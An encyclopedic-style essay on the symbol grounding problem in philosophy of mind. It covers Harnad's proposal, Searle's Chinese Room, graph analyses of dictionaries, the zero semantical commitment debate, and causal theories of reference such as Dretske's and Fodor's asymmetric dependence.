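# Symbol grounding: how mental symbols come to refer to things in the world

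## What it means for a symbol to refer

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol inside a mind or a machine can be about something in the world without an outside interpreter to give it meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the meanings in people's heads. The question is older than the name, and philosophers of mind and language have asked it about neurons and thoughts as well as computer programs.

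The word "horse" can appear on the page of a book, in the head of someone reading the book, and in a running program. The ink on the page is connected to horses only because people read it, whereas the reader can pick out a horse without anyone's help. The program is more puzzling because it does things with the word, which a page cannot, but it is not obvious that this connects the word to horses. Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the earlier paper, frames the whole problem as whether a word in a computer is more like the word on the page or the word in the head.

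A symbol refers to a thing when it stands for that thing, which is called its referent. Reference is only part of what people ordinarily call meaning. When Harnad wrote in 2003, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" had the same referent but different meanings. Harnad credits the point to the logician Gottlob Frege, and mentions a suggestion that a word's meaning is the rule or the features by which a user picks out its referent. Philosophers of mind more often talk about content, which is what a mental or other internal state represents, and so what would make it correct or mistaken. For example, the thought that there is a horse in the field is false if the field is empty.

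A symbol's meaning is intrinsic when it exists for the system that uses the symbol, and derived when outside readers supply it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which takes up Harnad's question for language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that intrinsic meaning may still depend on facts far outside the system, such as its history, but not on anyone's interpretation. Their clearest example of merely derived meaning is a word that ants happen to trace in the sand.

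### Symbol systems

Harnad's 1990 definition of a symbol system is stricter than everyday usage. The system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer. Explicit rules, themselves strings of tokens, determine how tokens combine into composite strings and recombine, based only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, so that someone could read its strings as standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

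Arithmetic on paper meets every clause. The numeral 2 does not resemble a pair of objects, and the rules of addition mention only numerals, yet each correct line of working can be read as a true statement about quantities. A thermostat fails because, although one can describe it as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no token of that rule. In Harnad's view, neural networks also fail, because their patterns of connection are not broken down and recombined according to a formal syntax.

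That last exclusion is awkward because much of the later argument about reference concerns frogs' neurons and the internal states of networks. The word "symbol" therefore also needs a looser sense: a token, in a mind, in a machine or on paper, that a system handles according to its form and that someone could interpret as standing for something. Both senses raise the same problem, because a system can be fully interpretable even when every interpretation of it comes from outside. Harnad remarks that the numerals in a desk calculator mean no more, by themselves, than the numerals on a page of sums.

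### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle had made this problem famous ten years before Harnad's paper. His criticism focused on Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could use stored information about restaurants to answer "no", though that answer isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story, a position Searle called strong AI.

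In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He reads no Chinese, but he can follow the rules because they identify characters by shape alone. He uses them to decide which characters to hand out in response to others. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the characters he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands none of it, though he has everything a computer running the same program would have.

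*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, some program for Chinese would make anything that runs it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. So strong AI is false. Searle also drew the more general moral that the symbols a computer handles have "only a syntax but no semantics". On his view, their meaning is derived, because any aboutness they seem to have lies in the minds of the people who program the machine and read its output.

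Two of the replies matter for reference. According to the systems reply, the man is only a component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Ned Block and David Cole have objected that memorising a system does not turn a person into it. The result might be closer to two minds in one head, with the English speaker unaware of what the other understands. This objection has some force against Searle's conclusion that there is no understanding anywhere, but it doesn't explain how the second mind's symbol comes to stand for hamburgers, which is what a solution to the grounding problem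 must explain.

The robot reply tries to explain reference by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and working limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things around it. Searle first observes that this gives up the original claim that manipulating formal symbols is enough. He then changes the story so that some of the characters reaching the man come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms. The man knows neither fact, follows the same rules as before, and understands no more than he did.

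The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that this shows less than Searle thought. A man shuffling paper inside the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every causal link is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. On reference alone, he still seems to have the stronger argument, because the man's ignorance of what the symbols stand for doesn't settle whether they stand for anything. Neuroscientists have good reasons to treat the firing of some cells in the visual cortex as representing edges, even though no cell knows what an edge is.

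### Reference, understanding and consciousness

The argument just given depends on separating three things that Searle tends to treat as one. A symbol may refer to horses, someone may understand the symbol (grasp what it refers to and be able to reason with it), and understanding it may feel like something. Searle tests for all three by asking what the man in the room would notice about himself. In a 2010 summary, he said the Chinese room argument shows that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (intentionality is the philosopher's term for aboutness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument, which concerned understanding, does not directly support this restatement.

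Harnad partly separates grounding from consciousness. In the 2003 article, grounding is the capacity to pick out referents, and consciousness is a second property that a grounded system might lack. A robot could live among people for a lifetime, behaving indistinguishably from them, and there might still be, as Harnad puts it, "no one home". On this view, grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. But Harnad concedes in the same article that the word "ungrounded" had relied on the contrast between inert words on a page and consciously meaningful words in a head. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a blog post answering Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad professed not to know what "intrinsic meaning" means, which is odd because Harnad's 1990 paper asks how to make meaning intrinsic. Harnad wants to know whether the words mean something *to* the system.

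Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a system can have internal states with content but no mind, no understanding of language and no experience. A good practical reason to accept this is that otherwise nobody could say whether a frog's neuron represents flies until somebody had settled what frogs feel. But some philosophers will regard the result as a theory of something else. Terry Horgan, for one, holds that genuine aboutness requires states with a felt character of their own. If he is right, an account of reference in terms of causes or history describes at most something related to, but less than, what happens when a person thinks of a horse.

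### Five senses of "grounding"

The word "grounding" can itself cause confusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, which they illustrate with a system's internal word for dog. Referential grounding connects the word to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to a sensory representation inside the same system, such as a stored image of a dog. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". In communicative grounding, two speakers check and adjust their usage until both use "dog" for the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts, much as MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, looked up symptoms in a set of medical rules.

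They argue that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem, because the other four connect representations to other representations. We can ask what makes an image an image of a dog, just as we can ask what makes the word "dog" refer to dogs. The same question applies to a database entry and to the understanding that two speakers reach, since each speaker's internal states must already be about something. They allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit, but such words do not stand for things in the world.

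They count Harnad's own solution, which relies on the senses, among the failures. In the 2023 post, Harnad agrees that the problem is how words connect to their referents, such as "apples" to apples, and he locates that connection in the capacity to recognise and handle actual apples. That capacity is more than a link between a word and a stored picture, so the classification looks a little unfair to him. There is little dispute that the problem is about reference. Even Cojocariu (2026), who thinks it remains unsolved for language models, accepts in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the referential sense is the relevant one. "Grounded", without an adjective, is therefore best reserved for a symbol whose reference does not depend on an outside interpreter.

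### Four accounts and three questions

Causation is one thing that could tie a symbol to its referent without an interpreter. *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the starting idea that thoughts are about dogs because dogs cause them. A second answer is natural selection. On this view, called teleosemantics, an internal state represents what it has the biological function of responding to or of guiding action towards. A third answer is learning, so that a symbol refers to whatever its user came to apply it to through experience, correction and success. A fourth is that a symbol refers when its user's ontology, the list of things and properties that a mind or theory treats as existing, matches what really exists. These answers can be combined. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for instance, require both a causal connection and a history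 of selection, and count learning as a kind of selection.

Anyone who defends one of these accounts, or a mixture, has to answer three questions. The first is what fixes a symbol's referent. To answer it, they must identify a relation between the symbol and the thing that does not already involve meaning. Saying that "horse" refers to horses because its user intends it to doesn't help, since the intention is itself about horses and needs the same explanation.

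Mental symbols can also misrepresent the world. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not mistaken about anything. A person who sees a cow through fog and thinks "horse" is mistaken, and this is possible only because the thought still means horse when a cow prompts it. If a symbol referred to whatever triggered it, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats the distinction between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject. Misrepresentation also occurs far below the level of thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which edge-detecting neurons fire and people see a triangle's outline where none is printed. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, identifies explaining error as the advantage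 that theories based on biological function have over their naturalistic rivals.

The third question is why a symbol refers to one thing and not to another that always accompanies it. Whenever someone sees a horse, there is also a horse-shaped pattern of light on the retina and a side of the horse that faces the viewer. Philosophers call the horse the distal cause and the pattern of light the proximal cause. The same history of causes, or of successes, seems to fit all three candidates. When an account leaves several candidates equally good, the reference is indeterminate.

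Opinions differ on how much this indeterminacy matters. Bergman, writing about teleosemantics, finds much discussion of it but no consensus, and argues for taking seriously the option of accepting it as a real feature of some representations, much as people live with vague words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such worries misguided once theories of content are seen as scientific explanations. That is reasonable where the explanation of behaviour doesn't depend on the choice between candidates. It is harder to accept in the case of the horse and the retina, where the choice determines whether the symbol refers to anything in the outside world.

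## The Chinese dictionary: Harnad's problem and his solution

The man in Searle's Chinese Room has rules written in a language he can read. Harnad's thought experiment removes those rules, and the only source of information is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in other Chinese words. Harnad considers two people who try to learn Chinese from it.

The first person already speaks another language. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings, so the learner goes in circles without finding out what any of them mean. Harnad thinks this is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts and secret codes manage something very similar. The second person has no first language and has to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone, which Harnad thinks is impossible.

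Unlike the second learner, a decipherer already understands many things that the unknown signs might stand for. Cryptologists count how often signs occur and guess what an ancient people or an enemy government was likely to be writing about. A sign that often appears next to numerals in the ruins of a storehouse may name a kind of goods, but only someone who knows about goods and storehouses can make that guess. The second learner could collect the same statistics but would have no candidate meanings to apply them to. Harnad adds that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. He doesn't prove any of this, but he asks how such a learner could ever get from symbols to their meanings, and says that a model of the mind made purely of symbols is in the same position.

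Fodor replies that symbols need the right kind of link to the world. Harnad objects that finding that link is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, and he tries to describe the link in his own proposal.

### From icons to names

Harnad starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is telling inputs apart and judging how alike they are. Someone can compare two horses this way without knowing what they are. Identification is assigning an input to a category, such as calling a horse a horse and not a mule or a stone.

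Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. The copies are analogue, meaning that they preserve the shape of the pattern instead of translating it into arbitrary tokens. To judge whether two things look alike, the brain lays one icon over the other and registers how much they differ, without needing an inner observer to look at them.

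Icons are no use for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, as icons of horses do with icons of mules. They might be enough if there were wide gaps between kinds of things, but many things are easy to confuse. Harnad therefore adds categorical representations, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from whatever the viewer might mistake for them. Those features depend on the alternatives. Four legs distinguish horses from ostriches but not from mules, so a learner who meets a mule for the first time has to find another feature, perhaps the ears.

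Some of these feature detectors may be inborn, but Harnad expects most of them to be learned, because evolution could hardly have supplied a detector for every category people would need. He suggests a neural network as the learning mechanism. The network receives icons together with feedback about their names. It adjusts the weight it gives to each feature, and to combinations of features, until it names the examples correctly. The system then reliably produces the arbitrary name "horse" when a horse is there.

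Harnad denies that this response means anything yet. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a set of names for categories is "just an inert taxonomy". The names become symbols in his strict sense only when the system can combine them into statements about what belongs to what. Suppose that a learner has acquired "horse" and "stripes" by the route just described. The learner can then take on a third word by description alone:

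"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The new word inherits its grounding from the other two. Someone who had never seen a zebra could identify one from the description by using their existing detectors for horses and stripes. Harnad took the example from a Chinese dictionary, whose entry for zebra reads "striped horse". That entry would only lead a learner with no first language from one meaningless symbol to others. Harnad thinks that combining grounded words in this way, with a few logical words such as "not" and "all", could generate the rest of a language.

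Harnad proposes two tests of whether such a system has meanings of its own. The formal test is whether its tokens make up a symbol system. The behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he considers the interpretation of its symbols intrinsic, because it is fixed by what the system can do. But he concedes at the end of the paper that passing is "no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning", though he thinks a model with the full range of human abilities is as close as anyone can hope to get. This concession matters more to whether the system understands its symbols than to whether they refer to things.

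### A dictionary as a graph

If composition can do so much, only some words need a direct connection to the world. Harnad and several colleagues set out to find how many. Their paper, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008), treats a dictionary as a directed graph in which each word is a point with an arrow to every word it helps define. A reader can learn a new word once they know every word in its definition. A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader can learn the rest of the dictionary in this way, and a minimal grounding set is one of the smallest possible size.

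An eight-word dictionary is enough to show how this works. Function words such as "a", "not" and "with" don't count.

| Word | Definition | Words it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | not light | light |
| band | a stripe | stripe |
| stripe | a light or dark band | light, dark, band |
| animal | a horse or the like | horse |
| rider | someone on a horse | horse |
| horse | an animal for a rider | animal, rider |
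| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |

Suppose a reader already knows "light", "band" and "horse". On a first pass through the dictionary they can learn "dark", "animal" and "rider", on a second "stripe", and on a third "zebra", so the three words are enough to learn the other five. If the reader starts with "animal" instead of "horse", they can learn "dark" and "stripe" but then get stuck, because "horse" and "rider" are defined in terms of each other.

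No set of two words is enough. "Light" and "dark" define each other, as do "band" and "stripe", and "horse" and "animal", so the reader must know at least one word from each pair in advance. The word from the third pair must be "horse", because only "horse" also breaks the circle with "rider". That leaves four minimal grounding sets, each containing "horse", either "light" or "dark", and either "band" or "stripe".

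Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that, in any dictionary, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a reader knows none of the words in a circle, they can't learn any of those words from definitions alone, because each definition uses another word in the circle. If they know a word in every circle, the remaining words form no circles, so there is always one whose definition uses only known words. Finding a smallest grounding set is NP-hard, and the known methods can take impossibly long on large graphs.

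The dictionary can first be shrunk by removing words that appear in no definition, such as "zebra", since the other words can be defined without them. Repeating this until every remaining word appears in a remaining definition leaves the kernel, which here has seven words. Within the kernel, "light" and "dark" are defined using only each other, and "horse", "animal" and "rider" are defined using only one another. These five words form the core. "Band" and "stripe" also define each other, but their definitions need "light" and "dark" as well, so they are called satellites.

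### What real dictionaries look like

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, again including Harnad, applied the method to four English dictionaries. Two were dictionaries for learners, Cambridge and Longman, and two were larger works, Merriam-Webster and the lexical database WordNet. The learners' dictionaries are supposed to define everything with a controlled vocabulary of about 2,000 words, but the team found that both also use words outside it. To get graphs that a computer could handle, the team kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, treated each definition as an unordered list of words, and used only each word's first meaning for each part of speech.

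| | Cambridge | Longman | Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (first meanings) | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Satellites | 232 | 540 | 2,978 | 3,410 |
| Minimal grounding set | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

The kernel is about a tenth of each dictionary, and the minimal grounding sets are about one and a half per cent. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close approximations that took several days to compute. Each dictionary has only one kernel but a vast number of minimal sets, all drawn from that kernel, so there is no single list of basic English words. A reader who knew the 373 words in one such set could in principle learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary by looking them up.

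Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues do not think anyone learns a language that way. They expect people to keep mixing direct experience with verbal explanation all their lives. They insist only that some words must come from experience at the start, when there are no others to explain them with.

If that is right, people should learn the words deep in the dictionary's structure at a young age. The team checked this against ratings of when people learn some 30,000 English words and how concrete 40,000 words are. In all four dictionaries, people learn core words earliest on average, then satellites, then the words outside the kernel. Satellites are the most concrete group, while the core is about as concrete as the rest of the dictionary. None of these differences is large, and they shrink considerably after adjusting for how often people use the words, especially in the larger dictionaries. People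 tend to learn common words early, and common words are also useful for writing definitions, which might explain much of the pattern without appealing to grounding.

The finding on concreteness looks especially fragile. In 2008, Blondin Massé and colleagues mentioned early results in which kernel words were more concrete than others. In *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), Picard, Lord and colleagues reported that the satellites were less concrete, the reverse of the 2016 result.

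A newer study of eight dictionaries doesn't settle the matter. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) built one set of graphs with the old method and another in which software first translated each definition into a network of concepts. Shrinking the old kind of graph had no obvious effect on how early people learn the remaining words or how concrete those words are. In the new kind, the remaining concepts were learned younger but were also more abstract. This result too needs some caution, because the translation lost more definitions than the old method did. The sizes of the kernels and minimal sets are much better established than the kinds of words they contain.

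### Abstract words

Harnad's zebra is an easy case because people can see both horses and stripes. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues consider harder ones. They think people could learn "good" and "true" from examples, much as they learn "red", if somebody pointed out what is good and what is not. "Quark" would be much harder. Their most extreme case is the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone aims a sense organ or an instrument at it. They say its definition is as well grounded as that of "apple", although nobody could learn the word by direct experience.

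The peekaboo-unicorn shows that composition can produce concepts of things the senses can't detect. But it also casts doubt on Harnad's 2003 description of grounding as the capacity to pick out referents. Nobody can pick out a peekaboo-unicorn, and none exist. The learner understands what one would be, so the concept has content but no referent. A theory of how words get their content from other words seems to handle this case, but the behavioural test can't be applied to it.

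A detector for horses can rely on features of the retinal image, but good things such as a kept promise and a well-aimed kick have very little visible in common. Harnad answers that only purely sensory categories need features common to all their members, and that higher categories may be built from symbols instead. That helps only if "good" can be defined in more concrete terms. Dictionary definitions tend to be circular, and Blondin Massé and colleagues give an example in which "good" is "not bad" and "bad" is "not good". The learner therefore has to acquire one of the two words in some other way, and pointing at examples may not be enough, since two people can agree on every example so far and still differ about the next one.

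The dictionary data give some indication of how common this difficulty is. Core words make up 84 per cent of the minimal sets in the Cambridge dictionary and 51 per cent in WordNet, and the core is no more concrete than ordinary vocabulary. This suggests that many of the words that must be learned without definitions are fairly abstract. We would not expect this if people learned concrete words through the senses and the rest from definitions. The inference is uncertain, however, because the minimal sets might contain the more concrete words of the core. The 2016 paper contradicts itself on this point. Its main text describes the core words in the minimal sets as less concrete than core words chosen at random, but a figure caption describes them as more concrete.

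### Do the sensory categories already refer?

All of this concerns how reference might spread from some words to others, which requires the first words to have referents already. Blondin Massé and colleagues explicitly assume that they do, and end their paper with the remark that "only the senses can reach the referent".

Harnad says little in his 1990 paper about how the senses link categorical representations to objects. He writes that this link poses no problem because it is "a purely causal connection" running from the object through the pattern on the sense organs to changes inside the learner. But when someone sees a horse, that chain includes the pattern of light on the retina as well as the horse, so causation alone doesn't explain why the representation refers to the horse and not the pattern.

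A footnote in the same paper illustrates the gap with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which shares every feature they had been relying on. It is even possible that everything they had called gold so far was fool's gold. Harnad replies that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along, and that the old features were close enough to start from. This sounds right, but it means that the word refers to gold because of what people were trying to pick out, not because of the features, and an intention to pick out gold is already about gold. Harnad says that he is interested in how people could find their way to real gold, and sets aside the question of what there is to be found. His proposal is persuasive as an account of recognition, and it includes a mechanism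 that one can build, but it seems incomplete as an account of reference because it doesn't explain how the intention comes to be about gold.

### Zero semantical commitment

The best-known criticism of Harnad's solution takes up this point. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposals, beginning with Harnad's, and judged them by a requirement that they call the zero semantical commitment condition. It has three clauses:

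- The system must not start out with any meanings already installed.
- Nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.
- The system may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, provided that these are not themselves semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi call what the second clause forbids "externalism". This is different from the view, also called externalism, that reference depends partly on facts outside the user's head. The condition is meant to rule out circular explanations, which appeal to meanings that the robot already had or that its programmers gave it.

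Taddeo and Floridi conclude that all eight proposals fail. To show why Harnad's does, they imagine a robot called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal" by itself. If the networks learn under supervision, the grounding comes from the person who chose the training examples and corrected the answers. Networks that learn without supervision look for patterns in the data on their own, but Taddeo and Floridi argue that these still need built-in biases, and that somebody has to check whether the patterns make sense. They also ask what makes a picture of one particular white horse stand for horses in general, and not for white things.

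These objections vary widely in strength. A teacher who marks a child's exercises doesn't thereby make the child's words meaningful only to the teacher, so it is hard to see why checking a network's output should have that effect. The complaint about built-in biases is also hard to reconcile with the third clause. Every learner has to favour some patterns over others, and Taddeo and Floridi don't explain when such a preference stops being a permitted resource and becomes a forbidden meaning. Showing the network a few brown horses and a white cow would normally be enough to separate being a horse from being white. With or without the condition, the difficulty remains for properties that no example can separate, such as being a horse and looking like one from the front, in a robot that has only ever seen horses from the front.

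Two years later, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2007) offered their own answer. They proposed that the first meanings of a robot's symbols are internal states that correlate directly with the robot's actions. Floridi later gave the example of a simple machine that follows walls. The process is supposed to work without any purpose guiding it, since a purpose would bring in a standard of success from outside.

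Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replies that no system can meet the condition, including the wall-following machine. Using a symbol requires being able to use it rightly or wrongly, and Müller argues that there is no right or wrong without goals. If the machine has goals, they were either built in or supplied from outside, and Floridi rejects rival robots for the same reasons. If it has no goals, it resembles a sunflower turning towards the sun, and there is no reason to credit it with meanings. Living things also fail the condition, because any species that developed symbols did so over many generations, and each new member is born with the results.

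Müller's argument depends on reading the condition so strictly that it forbids goals as well as meanings. He himself notes that a goal isn't yet a meaning, since plants have goals but no semantics. On a milder reading, a system could start with needs and ways of telling whether they are satisfied, and develop its symbols from there. This reading seems better because it still rules out circular explanations, which was the purpose of the condition, without implying that human infants fail it.

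The feedback that trains Harnad's horse detector need not come from anyone who knows the word "horse". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe a hungry person faced with edible mushrooms and poisonous toadstools that look very much like them. A companion who knows the difference can explain it, but someone alone would have to learn it by eating them and getting ill from the toadstools. Nothing in that process supplies a meaning from outside. But the illness counts as a correction, rather than just another effect of eating toadstools, only because the person needs to eat and stay alive.

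## A cow mistaken for a horse: reference through causation

Harnad thought the connection between a horse and the mental symbol for it was purely causal, and he saw no problem with that. According to the simplest causal theory, a symbol refers to horses only because horses cause it to occur. Philosophers write such a symbol in quotation marks, so "horse" is something in the head, perhaps the firing of a group of neurons, rather than the animal.

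Causation can settle which of two things a picture represents when it resembles both equally. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the recent discussion, considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a photograph of Judy apparently because she played the right causal part in producing it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, adds that resemblance, unlike representation, runs in both directions. Judy looks like her photograph, but she doesn't represent it. Fodor thinks some kind of causal theory is the best hope for explaining how one thing can be about another, although most of his paper discusses problems with the causal theories he knew.

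### The disjunction problem

On a dark night, someone sees a cow in a field and thinks "horse". The simplest causal theory can't count this as a mistake. It says that a symbol refers to whatever causes it, and since both horses and cows cause this one, it means *horse or cow*. The thought is therefore true of the cow. Boghossian discusses this case in *Naturalizing Content* and points out that the same thing happens with every mistake. Whatever the thinker misidentifies is one of the symbol's causes, so the theory adds it to what the symbol means. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the resulting contents are joined by "or".

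Saying that cows trigger the symbol only rarely or unreliably doesn't solve the problem. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, replies that anyone can make the connection reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail, down to this cow, this light and this viewer. Fodor traces the problem to the fact that something has to exist or happen to have effects. If the state of affairs that causes a symbol is also the one that would make it true, then the symbol is true whenever it occurs.

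Someone can also think "horse" without mistaking anything for a horse, for example on hearing the question "What do jockeys ride?", or because of a drug or an electrode in the brain. The thought prompted by the question is still about horses, not about questions. A causal theorist therefore has to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from all the others, without relying on what the symbol already means.

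Stampe proposed, and Fodor briefly agreed, that a symbol's reference depends only on what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and short range. Fodor came to think that this works only for things that have a purpose. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on several things, but we know that it represents the air temperature because that is what thermometers are for. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket also varies slightly with air temperature and body heat, but it isn't meant to measure either, so nothing makes one of them what the diameter represents and the other a background condition. Fodor adds that even if "horse" means *horse* in daylight, it doesn't follow that it means the same in the dark. Some philosophers look for the missing purposes in natural selection, which goes beyond causation alone.

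### Dretske's probability condition

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske replaced bare causation with information. An internal state carries the information that a horse is present when the probability that a horse is present, given that state, is 1, and would be lower without it. A state that guarantees a horse also guarantees an animal, so Dretske takes the state's content to be the most specific information it carries.

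Suppose someone walks past 100 horses, 100 cows and many trees at dusk. Eighty of the horses and ten of the cows cast a horse-like pattern on the walker's retina. The pattern triggers the symbol "horse" nine times out of ten, and nothing else triggers it. The symbol therefore occurs 81 times, in response to 72 horses and nine cows. When "horse" occurs, the probability that the walker is seeing a horse is 72/81, or about 0.89, which fails the condition. The probability that the walker is seeing either a horse or a cow is 1, which meets it.

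Lowering the required probability to 0.85 would let *horse* meet the condition. But Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, object that any such threshold is arbitrary, and *horse or cow* would meet it too, since it is always at least as probable as *horse*. Dretske's own solution was to apply the condition only during a learning period, when a teacher ensures that only horses trigger the symbol.

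### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, accepts that cows and questions trigger "horse" but treats their power to do so as borrowed from horses. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the four conditions of the 1990 version. Applied to horses, they imply that "horse" means *horse* if:

- it is a law that horses cause "horse";
- horses actually cause some occurrences of "horse";
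- whenever things of another kind cause "horse", their doing so depends on horses' doing so, and not the other way round;
- things other than horses actually cause some occurrences of "horse".

These conditions are together enough for a symbol to have that content, but Fodor doesn't claim that every symbol gets its content this way.

The third condition excludes cows from the symbol's meaning. A cow on a dark night triggers "horse" because it looks like a horse. If horses no longer triggered the symbol, cows wouldn't either. But if the walker learned to spot a cow by its horns, cows would stop triggering the symbol and horses would still trigger it. The dependence runs only one way, so the symbol means *horse* and the thought about the cow is false. The question about jockeys also triggers "horse" only because horses do.

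The dependence must hold at a single moment, so the order of learning is irrelevant. A child may learn "horse" from picture books years before meeting a horse. The test is whether pictures would still trigger the symbol now if horses did not.

Ned Block objected that a string of letters such as "cow" could have meant *tree*. In a world where it did, trees would cause people to produce it and cows wouldn't, so its links to other things don't all depend on its link to cows. Fodor replied that getting from our world to that one takes two changes, breaking the link with cows and creating one with trees. His theory requires only that a world where cows alone trigger the symbol be more like ours than any world where other things do and cows don't. Mariano answers that independent links already exist. Someone who once saw the letters "cow" carved into a tree might think of them whenever they see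 that tree, whatever happened to cows. This seems to be more of a problem for a theory about strings of letters than for one about thoughts of cows, but Mariano is right that Fodor needs a way to specify which he means.

Cummins objects to the third condition itself. His example uses mice and shrews, but the argument also works for horses and cows. Both animals trigger "horse" by producing a horsey look. If the look stops triggering the symbol, horses and cows both stop triggering it, so the dependence is mutual. If instead horses stop producing the look, perhaps because a disease disfigures them, cows on dark nights still trigger "horse" and horses don't, which is the opposite of what Fodor needs. Fodor gets the right answer only if the horse link is broken by making the look lose its effect, while the cow link is broken by making cows lose the look. Cummins concedes that Fodor could write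 this into the definition, but doubts that the result would explain why the symbol means *horse*.

Things that people can't tell apart cause further trouble for Fodor's conditions. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time nobody could distinguish them chemically. Anything that stopped one from triggering "jade" would have stopped the other, so the dependence between the two links was not one-way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the symbol could not then mean *jadeite*, *nephrite* or even *jade* under these conditions. A suitable electrode could also presumably make the relevant neurons fire whether or not horses had any effect on them. A symbol that an electrode actually triggered would therefore break the third condition.

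Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody has explained why the dependence should hold. The natural explanation is that cows trigger "horse" only because the symbol means *horse* and the viewer has mistaken a cow for one, which assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to produce. A purely physical explanation would have to show why one cause of some neurons' firing has this special status, and the case of the electrode suggests that many causes would trigger the symbol even if horses didn't. Boghossian adds that Fodor hasn't escaped his own criticism of theories that appeal to normal conditions. Fodor objected that they assume a situation in which only a symbol's referent could cause it, and on Boghossian's reading, asymmetric dependence also requires a possible world of that kind.

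### Which link in the chain?

Causal theories face a problem even when no one mistakes a cow for a horse. When a person sees a horse, the horse reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and the symbol "horse" occurs. Each of these steps helps cause the symbol, and so does the farmer who left the horse in the field. The distance problem, which philosophers usually call the distality problem, is to explain why the symbol refers to the horse and not to an earlier or later cause.

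The causal chain can always have more links. If the person watches the field through a security camera, the chain also includes a lens, a cable and a screen, but the thought is still about a horse. A hologram could produce the same pattern on the retina without any horse, and so could a computer connected to a brain in a vat. People fooled in these ways are mistaken only if "horse" refers to something beyond the pattern.

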